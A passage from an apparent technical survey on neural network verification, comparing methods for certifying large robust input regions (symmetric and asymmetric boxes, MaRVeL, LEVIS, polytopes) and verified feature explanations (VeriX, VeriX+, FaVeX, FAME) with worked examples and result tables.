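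A verifier with a time limit may also fail to verify a box that is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests verifiers on boxes that are known to be robust because of how the networks were built, so a "timeout" or "unknown" result can only be a failure of the verifier. Since boxes near the decision boundary are the hardest to verify, a method that gets more time per call can return larger regions even if its search is no better. MaRVeL took about 20 times as long as the methods it was compared with, though more time would probably not have helped those methods much, because their bounds were the limiting factor.

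The starting box matters more for uniform methods than for others, because they preserve the differences or ratios between its half-widths. With linear relaxation in the example network, uniform scaling reaches an area of 1.44 from a square, 2 from half-widths of 1 and 2, and 2.25 from half-widths of 0.5 and 2, which is the largest area any symmetric box can reach. Dimitrov and colleagues gave both methods the same box, fitted around attacks. Such a box suits PARADE better than uniform shrinking, which always contracts towards the box's centre. That centre may be a poor place for a region, and may not even be adversarial. A stronger uniform baseline would try several centres, such as the attack images with the largest margins, and search for the largest verifiable cube around each.

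By these standards, the pixel experiment is a fair test of PARADE against plain uniform shrinking, because both methods started from the same boxes and the baseline had more time. It supports the conclusion that moving the bounds separately is clearly better than moving them all together. It is unknown how much of the advantage would remain against the best uniform region near the same attacks. The geometric experiment meets the condition on time, but its baseline cannot shrink regions at all, so its figures do not compare PARADE with uniform shrinking.

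## Growing a box with a separate width for each input feature

A method can also start from the reference input and grow a box outwards until the decision boundary or the verifier's imprecision stops it. Binary search is enough to find a single radius, but not 784 separate widths, because widening one feature may require narrowing another. Choosing the widths requires information about how each one affects the margin that the verifier can prove. Three methods obtain this information from gradients. They differ mainly in their verifier and in whether the box can extend further on one side of the input than on the other.

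### Maximizing the volume of a symmetric box

Liu and colleagues look for the half-widths ε₁, …, εₙ that

maximize Σ log εⱼ subject to M(ε) ≥ δ,

where M(ε) is the verifier's lower bound on the margin over the box and δ is a small positive constant. To compute M, they take the lowest possible score of the predicted class and subtract the highest possible score of each other class. These two extremes may occur at different inputs, so M can be lower than a direct bound on the difference would be.

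M comes from explicit formulas, so the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to every half-width. The slopes of the lines bounding each activation depend on that neuron's bounds, which depend on the half-widths, so the derivative has to include this effect. Liu and colleagues therefore enclose each activation between two parallel lines, whose slope has a closed formula. Parallel lines also save memory, because the computation keeps one list of matrices instead of the four that CROWN keeps.

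A simple condition describes the best box. Widening any feature by one percent adds the same amount to the log-volume, so at the optimum it must also use up the same amount of margin for every feature. Otherwise the box could gain volume by widening a cheap feature and narrowing an expensive one. If the bound is linear, M = m − Σ|wⱼ|εⱼ, the condition gives

εⱼ = m/(n|wⱼ|),

so each feature uses one nth of the margin m. The largest cube has the half-width m/Σ|wⱼ|. The geometric mean half-width of the best box is larger than that by the factor

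(arithmetic mean of the |wⱼ|) / (geometric mean of the |wⱼ|).

This factor is 1 if all features are equally sensitive, and it grows as their sensitivities become more unequal.

In the example network, linear relaxation proves a margin of 3 − 4a − b for a box with half-widths a and b, so the weights are 4 and 1. The largest box this certifies has half-widths 3/(2 × 4) = 0.375 and 3/(2 × 1) = 1.5, for an area of 2.25. The largest square has a half-width of 0.6 and an area of 1.44. The arithmetic mean of the weights is 2.5 and their geometric mean is 2. The ratio of these means, 1.25, equals the ratio of the box's geometric mean half-width, 0.75, to the square's half-width, 0.6.

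### Solving it with prices

For a real network there is no closed solution. An obvious approach is to maximize the log-volume minus a penalty, such as (ρ/2)S², where S is the shortfall, the amount by which M falls below δ. The result always violates the constraint a little, because a very small shortfall costs almost nothing. Raising ρ reduces the violation but makes the problem numerically unstable. Liu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a price p for each unit of shortfall and adjusts it as it goes:

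1. Start with p = 0.
2. Follow the gradient to maximize Σ log εⱼ − pS − (ρ/2)S².
3. Add ρS to p, but never let p fall below zero. Go back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Multiply all half-widths by 0.99 until the box verifies.

If there are several other classes, each has its own Lagrange multiplier. The penalty stops changing once the box satisfies the constraint by a large enough margin. To keep the half-widths positive, the method optimizes their square roots. It also caps the length of the gradient, which can become very large when a half-width is close to zero.

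With ρ = 1, a negligible δ and an exact solution in every round, the example network gives:

| Round | Price p | a | b | 4a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.445 | 1.781 | 3.562 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.386 | 1.543 | 3.086 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.377 | 1.508 | 3.015 |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.375 | 1.501 | 3.003 |
| After scaling by 0.99 | | 0.372 | 1.486 | 2.973 |

With the penalty alone, the optimization would have stopped at the box in the first row. The Lagrange multiplier shrinks the box towards the right size, but after the fourth round the box is still slightly too large to be certified. The final scaling fixes this with a single multiplication, giving an area of 2.21, close to the optimum of 2.25.

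On conventionally trained networks, the gain over the best cube varied widely between datasets. The geometric mean half-width rose by 13 to 18 percent on handwritten digits and by 5 percent on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it more than tripled, from 0.0022 to 0.0072. If the linear formula is roughly accurate, the SVHN network's sensitivity must vary much more from one input feature to another than that of the other networks. Adversarial training increased the gain on all three datasets.

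### Letting the two sides differ

A symmetric interval can extend only as far as its more vulnerable side allows. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a classifier of one number between 0 and 1 that changes its prediction at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, the largest symmetric interval is [0.1, 0.5], and the largest asymmetric one is [0, 0.5]. Their system, Amoeba, gives every feature a left width εⱼ⁻ and a right width εⱼ⁺ and maximizes

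Σ log(εⱼ⁻ + εⱼ⁺).

The optimization follows the method of Liu and colleagues, including the Lagrange multipliers and the final scaling. Here, the scaling applies to the distances from the reference input to each side of the box.

Lowering x1 never changes the prediction of the example network, so asymmetry helps a great deal there. These are the largest certifiable areas if both inputs stay within [−2, 2]:

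| Verifier | Square | Symmetric box | Asymmetric box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.00 | 1.13 | 6 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.44 | 2.25 | 8 |
| Exact | 2.25 | 4.50 | 10 |

The exact verifier allows x1 in [−2, 0.5] and x2 in [−2, 2]. With linear relaxation, the best box has x1 in [−2, 0], with the reference input on its right edge. That box has more than three times the area of the best symmetric one, but it allows no increase in x1, the direction of the nearest counterexample. The symmetric objective can never produce such a box, because log εⱼ falls without limit as εⱼ approaches zero, whereas the sum εⱼ⁻ + εⱼ⁺ can stay large when one of its terms is zero. A user who needs some tolerance in both directions can set a minimum for each side.

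Neither of these two optimization problems constrains the box to the valid input range. A black pixel cannot become darker, so the lower half of a symmetric interval around it contains no valid values, and an asymmetric box can gain volume by extending into invalid values.

The benefit of asymmetry on real data is less clear. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, Li and colleagues report that the asymmetric box had a geometric mean width 1.41 times that of the uniform region and 1.33 times that of the symmetric box. Computing it took at most 19 percent longer than the symmetric method. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later added asymmetric widths to Liu and colleagues' code and compared the two versions on seven networks. The average diameter of the asymmetric boxes was only about 4 percent larger, and on one network it was slightly smaller.

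The two studies used different networks, different measures of size, and probably different verifiers. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe both earlier methods as based on CROWN, but Li and colleagues describe Amoeba as passing interval bounds from layer to layer. The later comparison isolates the effect of asymmetry better because both versions shared their code and bounds. It suggests that asymmetry brings a modest benefit with linear relaxation.

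### Steering with an exact verifier

Both methods need a verifier with differentiable formulas, which rules out the more precise MILP verifiers. MaRVeL, a system by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, avoids this restriction. When a MILP solver minimizes the margin over a box, it also returns an input where the minimum occurs, which they call a weakest point. The solver has no useful gradient, but one forward and one backward pass through the network give the network's gradient at a weakest point.

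MaRVeL maximizes the size of the box plus λ times its smallest margin. It starts with a box that contains only the reference input and repeats these steps:

1. Run DeepPoly to rule out classes that cannot win anywhere in the box. For each remaining class, run the MILP solver to find the smallest margin and the weakest points.
2. If all margins are positive, save the box. Then move every bound a small step in the direction that increases the objective.
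3. If some weakest point is a counterexample, go back to the last saved box and freeze the bounds that keep the counterexample out.
4. Stop when every bound is frozen or λ has become very small, and return the last saved box.

A bound also freezes when it reaches the end of the valid input range. If there are several weakest points, those with the lowest margins get the most weight. MaRVeL sets λ so that the two parts of the gradient initially have about the same length, and lowers λ whenever the box fails or grows too slowly.

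The gradient step is a heuristic, because moving an upper bound changes the smallest margin only if the weakest point lies on that bound. MaRVeL still applies the gradient at the weakest point to both bounds of the feature, which pushes the whole interval towards safer values. The heuristic cannot cause a false certificate, since the verifier checks every box.

It helps in the example network. If λ were zero, all four bounds would move outwards at the same speed, and the run would end at the maximal box with an area of 8.25, which reaches x1 = 0.75 on the right. With the margin term, the run goes differently. After a first small step, the weakest points lie on the right-hand side of the box, where the margin falls by 4 per unit of x1. With MaRVeL's starting value for λ, the left bound moves 2.4 units outwards for every unit that the two bounds of x2 move, and the right bound moves back by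 0.4. The right bound soon returns to the reference input and waits there while the other three reach the ends of the input range. The box then stops growing, so λ falls, and the right bound moves out again until it reaches 0.5. The result is the largest asymmetric box, with an area of 10. (This assumes that the solver returns weakest points symmetrically in x2.)

### When the result is provably maximal

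A counterexample lies outside the last saved box, so it exceeds at least one of that box's bounds, and often several. Freezing any one of them is enough to exclude it. The most permissive rule freezes the smallest set of bounds that excludes all the counterexamples found, called a minimal hitting set. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the final box is maximal under four conditions:

- MaRVeL freezes only a minimal hitting set.
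- The steps are small enough.
- The MILP verifier is precise.
- The run ends because every bound is frozen.

Extending any bound that has not reached the end of the input range would then include an adversarial example.

MaRVeL's default settings do not meet all of these conditions. They freeze every bound that any counterexample exceeds. Suppose that λ is zero in the example network, the last saved square has half-width 0.74 and the next has 0.76. All points on the right-hand side of the new square are equally weak. If the solver returns only the corner (0.76, 0.76), the default rule freezes the upper bounds of both inputs. Freezing x1's bound is correct, but x2 could have grown to 1.5, so the final area is about 6.2 instead of 8.25. A minimal hitting set would freeze only one of the two bounds, but that bound is guaranteed to be the right one only if the solver also returns other points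 on that side.

The default rule is faster because adversarial examples tend to occur in clusters, and excluding them one bound at a time takes many rounds in which the saved box does not grow. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried more permissive rules, including the one with the guarantee, with a limit of one hour, the average diameter of the boxes was at best 80 percent of the default rule's.

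The default settings also make the verifier less precise. It encodes at most 200 neurons per layer exactly, uses linear relaxation for the others, and stops each MILP after 100 seconds. The boxes are still certified, but they may not be maximal. One can prove only that each time MaRVeL froze bounds because of a counterexample, at least one of those bounds is maximal.

### How much larger the boxes are

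The first test used artificial data with two input features, where it is possible to compute the best box. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen copied the design from Liu and colleagues. Ten seed points in a square each represent a class, and every other point belongs to the class of the nearest seed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons and used a grid search over the decision boundaries to find the best box around each of 100 inputs. MaRVeL's boxes reached 93 percent of the optimal average diameter, compared with at most 26 percent for the two earlier methods. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input, and the earlier methods took 7.8.

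One of these runs took 90 steps to reach the box [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1]. The upper bound of the second input froze at step 25, when it reached the end of its range. A counterexample near the lower right corner froze two more bounds at step 89, and another counterexample froze the last one at step 90.

The main experiment covered seven fully connected networks, with 50 inputs each and a limit of one hour per input. One of the datasets describes PDF files, some of them malicious, by 135 features. The table gives average diameters:

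| Data and hidden layers | Cube, linear relaxation | Symmetric box, linear relaxation | Asymmetric box, linear relaxation | Cube, MILP | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 2 × 50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| PDF files, 2 × 100 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Digits, 2 × 50 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| Digits, 2 × 100 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
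| Clothing, 2 × 50 | 0.024 | 0.0295 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.191 |
| Clothing, 2 × 250 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 400 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

On average, MaRVeL's boxes had about five times the diameter of those from either earlier method. But in all seven rows, even the MILP cube was wider than both kinds of non-uniform box from linear relaxation, so the precision of the verification mattered more than the shape of the box.

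Separate widths also helped more when the verifier was precise. The median gain over the cube was about 10 percent for symmetric boxes with linear relaxation, while MaRVeL's boxes were a median of 2.6 times as wide as the MILP cube. This is probably because the relaxation becomes looser as the box grows, so widening a feature that hardly affects the true margin can still greatly reduce the provable margin. The comparison is not quite even, though, because MaRVeL maximizes the average diameter directly while the earlier methods maximize the volume.

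The earlier methods' code does not support convolutional networks, so on five convolutional networks MaRVeL was compared only with the MILP cube. Its boxes were 3.1 times as wide as the cube on average, ranging from nearly six times as wide on a network for digit images to about 20 percent wider on the deeper of two networks for clothing images.

MaRVeL needed an average of 34 minutes per input, compared with one or two minutes for the earlier methods. Stopping at the first counterexample cuts the average to 8 minutes, but continuing past it made the boxes 1.8 times as wide. On one convolutional network, the box at the first counterexample was still narrower than the MILP cube. On several networks, runs averaged more than 40 minutes, so many probably reached the one-hour limit before every bound was frozen. Those boxes could have grown further.

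### What the widths show about individual features

The separate widths also show which features the network relies on. Under a linear bound, the best half-width for a feature is inversely proportional to its weight, so the network is more sensitive to features with smaller half-widths. Liu and colleagues display the half-widths as an image, which they call a bounding map. For a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, the map looked like noise after conventional training but was easy to read after adversarial training, with small half-widths where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and a 1 has nothing.

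An asymmetric box also shows in which direction a change endangers the prediction. If a pixel may become much brighter but only slightly darker, darkening endangers the prediction, so Li and colleagues infer that a bright pixel there supports the predicted class. They plot the right width minus the left for each pixel. For one image of a T-shirt, this map had a T-shirt-shaped area where bright pixels supported the prediction and an area at the lower sleeves where dark pixels did. The network apparently recognized the T-shirt partly by its missing lower sleeves. The total widths do not show this difference because they were similar in both areas, and on that network they formed the outline of a coat for every image.

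They also tested whether narrow pixels are the vulnerable ones by restricting attacks to them. On a convolutional digit network, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for an adversarial example with a small Euclidean distance from the original. The unrestricted attack changed 415 pixels by a total of 28.8. Restricted to the narrowest pixels of the symmetric boxes, it changed 73 pixels by a total of 22.7. With the asymmetric boxes, it changed 57 pixels by a total of 19.5. All three versions fooled the network on every image, so the widths identify pixels that matter. But the Euclidean distance rose from 2.2 to 2.8 with the symmetric boxes and 3.0 with the asymmetric ones, because fooling the network through fewer pixels requires larger changes to each. The experiment has no control that selects pixels by a simpler rule, such as gradient size, so it does not show that computing boxes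 is worthwhile for this purpose.

The studies disagree about how much the shape of the box depends on the input. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the half-widths of boxes around different images. This measure is 1 for boxes with the same proportions and about 0.75 for random ones. On their conventionally trained networks the mean similarity was between 0.95 and 0.99, although the least similar pair on one network scored 0.23. They concluded that some features are more robust than others whatever the input.

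Li and colleagues found similar cosines but object that large widths dominate this measure, while the narrow pixels are the important ones. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much width has to move, and how far, to turn one map into another. For comparison, they give the average distance between images of different digits, which is 0.045. One of their networks had a mean cosine of 0.92 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.057, and they concluded that the shapes differ greatly between inputs. Their objection to the cosine is sound, but this conclusion is too strong. Across their eight digit networks, the distance ranged from 0.026 to 0.058 and was below 0.045 about as often as above it, so how similar the boxes are seems to depend on the network.

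The boxes also differ in which pixels appear robust. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the widths over 50 images for each of several digit and clothing networks. In the boxes from linear relaxation, the widest pixels were in the background. In MaRVeL's boxes, some of the widest were part of the digit or the item of clothing. They take this as evidence that the more precise verifier shows more accurately which pixels are robust. That may be right, but the difference in objectives could also explain part of the result. Under a linear bound, maximizing the log-volume gives each feature an equal share of the margin, whereas maximizing the sum of the widths allocates the margin to the least sensitive features first. Running MaRVeL's search with linear relaxation would help separate the two explanations.

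Any single map of the widths needs some caution because an input usually has many maximal boxes. In the example network, the half-width of x2 can be anything from two to four times that of x1. A pixel's interval may be narrow because the output is sensitive to that pixel, or the search may have used the available margin to widen another pixel's interval instead.

### Choosing the shape in advance or moving the centre

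If boxes for different inputs have similar proportions, there is no need to search for all the widths every time. Liu and colleagues suggest using the typical proportions as a starting point for new inputs, while Erdemir and colleagues fix the proportions using the training data. On a filter for spam accounts with 31 features, Erdemir and colleagues used a linear relaxation and tried to certify 1,000 accounts at ε = 0.3. They certified 35 percent of the accounts with a uniform region and 80 percent with a region based on the correlations between features. The two regions have different volumes at the same ε, so part of the difference may come from size instead of shape. Regions of this kind are also useful when the shape has a meaning of its own. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) recommends boxes for language models' sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers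 that represent sentences, because a small ball around one sentence may not contain any other sentence.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the uniform ball but moves its centre. It uses a MILP to find the nearest adversarial example and then others in chosen directions, moves the centre to the average of these points, and repeats until the radius stops changing. In the example network, if the end of the input range at x1 = −2 counts as a boundary, the best square has its centre at (−0.625, 0) instead of (0, 0). Its half-width grows from 0.75 to 1.375 and its area from 2.25 to 7.56, which is more than any symmetric box around (0, 0) can reach. A second version covers the space with many balls. *LEVIS* also replaces most of the binary variables with continuous ones, which made the search up to six times faster in the experiments, with an error of at most 0.004. Because the reference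 input may end up close to the ball's edge, the ball describes the input's surroundings more than the input's own tolerance.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives each feature one of only two widths. A chosen set of features may vary by up to ε and all the others stay fixed, so the method searches over sets of features instead of widths.

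## Freeing whole features, and regions bounded by polytopes

If a proof shows that fixing some features at their values in the reference input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, then the fixed features are a verified explanation of the prediction. A shorter explanation leaves more features free, so searching for one is also a way to search for a large region.

In the example network, if x1 stays at 0, x2 can take any value in [−2, 2] without changing the prediction, because the two ReLUs then sum to |x2|, which is at most 2. If x2 stays at 0, the prediction changes once x1 reaches 0.75. The shortest explanation is therefore {x1}, and its region is a vertical line segment through the reference input. Any region with a fixed feature has zero volume, so the usual measure of size here is the number of fixed features.

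Free features can usually change only within a limit. In *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), each may change by at most ε, so it can take any value only if ε is as wide as the whole input range. The explanation depends heavily on ε. For one image of a handwritten 0, every pixel was free when ε was 1 percent of the range, so the explanation was empty. At 5 percent, the fixed pixels roughly traced the digit.

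### One verifier call per feature

VeriX works through the features one at a time:

1. Rank the features from least to most influential.
2. Take the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the prediction holds when this feature and all those freed so far vary by up to ε, while the others stay fixed.
3. If the verifier returns a proof, free the feature. Otherwise, keep it fixed and save any counterexample.
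4. Go back to step 2 until the list is finished.

Step 2 has to include the features freed earlier, because two features that are each harmless alone can change the prediction together. One pass through the list is enough. If a counterexample prevents a feature from being freed, it would also lie in any larger region used to retest that feature, so the feature can never become free.

With a complete verifier, the result is minimal, meaning that freeing any other feature would admit a counterexample, but it may not be the shortest explanation. Take a classifier with the margin 2.5 − 2x1 − x2 − x3, the reference input (0, 0, 0) and ε = 1. Freeing x1 first uses up 2 of the 2.5, so x2 and x3 must stay fixed. Freeing x2 and x3 first leaves only x1 fixed, giving a minimal explanation half as long. Finding the shortest explanation is much harder than verification. *Do Feature Interactions Break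 Explainability?* (2026) reports that it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general neural networks, a level above NP, because the search has to choose a set of features and then prove that no input the set allows is a counterexample.

An incomplete verifier preserves the guarantee but not minimality. On the example network with ε = 0.7, both inputs can vary together, so a complete verifier returns an empty explanation. Linear relaxation can free either input alone, with bounds of 2.8 for x1 and 0.7 for x2, but its bound of 3.5 for the two together does not certify freeing both. It therefore frees whichever input it tests first and returns the other as the explanation, although neither needs to be fixed.

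Wu, Wu and Barrett measured the same effect on trained networks. For handwritten digits at ε = 5 percent, VeriX fixed an average of 181 of the 784 pixels with the complete verifier Marabou and 331 with DeepPoly. Marabou took 175 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 106. On traffic signs, where ε was only 0.5 percent, the averages were much closer, 357 and 385 pixels, because DeepPoly's relaxation is fairly tight on such small regions.

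They also compared VeriX with Anchors, a method that selects image segments that are usually sufficient for the prediction. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit but selected 495 pixels. When the researchers overlaid each of 100 Anchors explanations on 1,000 other images, only 37 preserved the prediction every time. VeriX proves that each of its explanations is sufficient, but only for changes of at most 5 percent. Overlaying an explanation on another image makes much larger changes, so neither the proofs nor the experiment shows that VeriX's explanations would pass the same test.

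### Better rankings and fewer calls

The ranking has a large effect on the length of the explanation. VeriX ranks pixels by how much the predicted class's score changes when each pixel is set to zero or inverted. This cut the average digit explanation from 294 pixels, with a random order, to 181. However, these changes are much larger than ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, which lets one feature at a time vary by ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries the features with the highest bounds first. Together with the paper's other changes, this reduced explanation size by up to 38 percent, on traffic signs.

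VeriX+ also tests features in groups. It uses the verifier to check whether half of the list can be freed at once, and if that fails, it splits the half again. This gives the same explanation as testing the features one at a time, because the order does not change. Two calls are enough if every feature can be freed, but if none can, the group calls are wasted, and a list of eight features takes 11 calls instead of eight. On digits, testing in groups cut the running time by up to 90 percent.

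*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, which combines the two approaches. It first tests features in groups, giving each group's verifier call a tenth of the normal time limit. The first time a feature tested alone fails, it switches to testing the remaining features one at a time, since long runs of free features are unlikely after that. It also reuses branches from earlier verifier calls. To find features that must stay fixed, it tries a very narrow attack before starting the verifier. The attack starts from the input that came closest to being misclassified in the previous call and changes only the newly added feature.

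The table gives average times per image for three search strategies that use the same verifier and ranking. The networks have two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons, and ε differs between rows.

| Network and data | Fixed features | Single features | Groups | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10, digits | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 2 × 10, traffic signs | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 2 × 50, digits | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
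| 2 × 50, traffic signs | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 2 × 50, CIFAR-10 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

Most of the gain came from the narrow attack. On the larger traffic-sign network, adding it cut the time from 275 to 55 seconds. FaVeX ranks features by a bound on the margin instead of the predicted class's score, which seems the better criterion because the verifier has to prove that the margin is positive. But the evidence is mixed. With the best bounds for each dataset, ranking by the margin shortened the CIFAR-10 explanations from 223 to 204 features but lengthened the digit explanations on the same kind of network from 77 to 83.

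On large networks, the verifier often times out, so the standard procedure may fix features that don't need to be fixed. In a test on only three CIFAR-10 images, using a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, this procedure took an average of seven hours per image and fixed 731 features without finding a counterexample. FaVeX has a second mode for this situation, which puts the undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in all later verifier calls. This makes counterexamples easier to find. This mode took under two hours per image and fixed 733 features, with counterexamples for 467 of them.

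In this mode, the certified region still allows only the proven features to vary, so it is no larger than before. The counterexamples are weaker evidence than in VeriX because they may depend on changes to the undecided features. They indicate which features matter most but do not prove that those features must stay fixed.

### Freeing many features with one linear bound

With linear relaxation, a verifier can free a whole group of features without ranking them in advance. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin, and changing a feature can reduce this bound by at most some amount. The verifier can free any set of features whose maximum reductions add up to less than the bound's value at the reference input. With two classes, starting with the features that have the smallest maximum reductions frees as many as possible. With more classes, the set must satisfy a separate limit for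 each competing class, and finding the largest such set is an NP-hard knapsack problem.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a greedy rule for this problem, repeatedly adding the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In a single round, the rule was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver and left, on average, at most nine more features fixed than the solver did.

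The bound has to hold for all values the free features can take, and on a large region it may be too loose to leave any budget. On the full domain of the example network, linear relaxation gives −3 − 2x1, which is already negative at the reference input. FAME therefore computes bounds for regions in which at most m features change at once, and tries different values of m. After freeing some features, it recomputes the bounds, letting those features and at most m others change. When it cannot free another group, it tests the remaining features with CROWN.

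On the example network with ε = 0.7, the bound for the whole square is 0.9 − 2x1. Freeing x1 can lower this bound by 1.4, which exceeds the budget of 0.9, while freeing x2 does not lower it at all. The method therefore frees x2 and keeps x1 fixed, which avoids the less informative explanation {x2} that a poor order produced above.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks. They also ran VeriX+ on FAME's results to remove any features that the linear bounds had kept unnecessarily:

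| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

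FAME found shorter explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, even though its verifier is much less precise. If VeriX+ processes features in a poor order, it can end with an explanation that is minimal but long, and a more precise verifier cannot fix that. The final run of VeriX+ removed very few features, so on these networks the choice of which features to free apparently mattered more than the verifier's precision.

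*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also reduces the work, but does so by merging neurons into a smaller network whose output ranges enclose those of the original. An explanation for the small network also holds for the original but may be longer than necessary, so the method gradually restores the merged neurons to make the explanation minimal.

### Intervals for the remaining features

Holding a feature at its exact value is often stricter than necessary. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev et al., 2023) starts from a minimal explanation and widens each fixed feature to a set of allowed values, while the free features may still take any value in their domain. For a numerical feature, the method raises the upper end of the interval as far as the proof allows and then lowers the lower end, in small steps or by binary search. It keeps that interval when it moves on to the next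 feature. If the solver's answers are exact, the resulting box is maximal up to the step size.

Their example is a rule for grading students, who get marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional project (R). The final score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and fixing Q and R guarantees that grade for any exam and homework marks. With steps of 0.2, the method widens Q to [0, 6.6] and R to [7, 8.8]. At Q = 6.8, full marks for the exam and homework would raise the score to 9.04, which is an A.

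On the example network with an exact verifier, the method frees x2 and then widens x1 from 0 to [−2, 0.5]. This gives the largest box of any kind, with an area of 10. With linear relaxation, the area depends on which end of the x1 interval the method moves first. If it raises the upper end first, that end reaches about 0.32, the bound then leaves no room to lower the other end, and the final area is 1.3. If it lowers the lower end first, that end reaches −2 and the area is 8.

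Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and it took about seven seconds per input on average. A tree compares each feature with a finite number of thresholds, so there are only finitely many intervals to try. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) implements the same idea for a neural network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. Minimal explanations left 38 percent of the features free on average. Widening the intervals for the others increased the share that could vary at least slightly to 79 percent, but took 40 solver calls instead of 13. The implementation limited the number of attempts at each widening, so some intervals could probably have been wider.

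### Cutting a box with a plane

A sloping plane can express a trade-off between features that intervals cannot, such as a higher cholesterol level being acceptable at a younger age. Linear relaxation produces such planes without extra computation. If the verifier's linear lower bound L on the margin is negative somewhere in the box, the box fails to verify, but the part where L is positive is still certified. Each rival class gives one plane, and together with the sides of the box these planes bound a polytope. In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) call these planes a polyhedral envelope of the decision boundary and also use them in training.

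On the example network, a square with half-width r gives

L(x) = 3 − 3r − 2x1.

At r = 0.7 this is 0.9 − 2x1, which is positive for x1 below 0.45. The full square fails to verify, but the part with x1 in [−0.7, 0.45] is certified. Its area is 1.61, larger than the 1.44 of the largest square that linear relaxation can certify.

The planes also give a certified radius. If Lᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + βᵢ is the bound for rival class i and x₀ is the reference input, the distance to that plane is

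dᵢ = Lᵢ(x₀)/‖wᵢ‖,

or zero if Lᵢ(x₀) is negative. The norm of wᵢ is the dual of the one that measures distance: the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, and the Euclidean length for ℓ2. The certified radius is the smallest dᵢ or the radius of the tested ball, whichever is smaller, since the bounds hold only inside that ball.

In the example, d = (3 − 3r)/2. The certified radius equals r up to r = 0.6, then falls steadily to zero at r = 1. An ordinary verifier certifies nothing when r is above 0.6. Bisection can use this smaller certified radius. When the search tested r = 0.675 with linear relaxation, the result was "unknown", which lowered only the upper end of the range. The planes from that same call certify a radius of 0.4875, so the lower end also rises from 0.45 to 0.4875.

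If inputs have a valid range, the radius can be larger, because only the distance to the nearest *valid* point on a plane matters. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk find this point by moving towards the plane, clipping every feature that leaves its range and recomputing the move for the others. This usually takes at most five rounds.

PARADE can return a polytope in the same way, by keeping the plane as a new side instead of moving the sides of the box. For example, if the margin is 1 − x₁ − … − xₙ and every feature ranges over [0, 1], the certified polytope has a volume of 1/n!, while the largest box below the plane has a volume of (1/n)ⁿ. With two features, the polytope is twice as large as the box. With 784 features, it is about 10³³⁹ times as large, which is a factor of only 2.7 per feature.

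Labbaf and colleagues obtain polytopes from a logical proof instead of a relaxation. Their solver first proves that the network cannot assign the reference input to another class. It then uses Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a weaker condition on the inputs that still rules out every other class. On the heart-attack network, this took one solver call and 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for the intervals. No feature had to keep its exact value.

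The polytopes and the interval boxes generally overlapped without either containing the other, but starting the interpolation from an interval box always gave a strictly larger region. The polytopes are harder to read, with an average of 51 inequalities. Removing the unnecessary inequalities enlarges the region. With one version of the method, this left about four inequalities, but it took 17 seconds per input and timed out on the larger networks. Labbaf and colleagues also found that running time rose steeply with network depth, because their solver has no techniques specific to neural networks.

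### Covering the robust set with many polytopes

A single convex region can cover only part of a complicated robust set, while preimage approximation is meant to cover all of it. The preimage of a class is the set of all inputs in a chosen domain that the network assigns to that class. In the example network, the preimage of class A has an area of 10.875, which is 68 percent of the domain's area of 16. The best box covers 10 of that 10.875.

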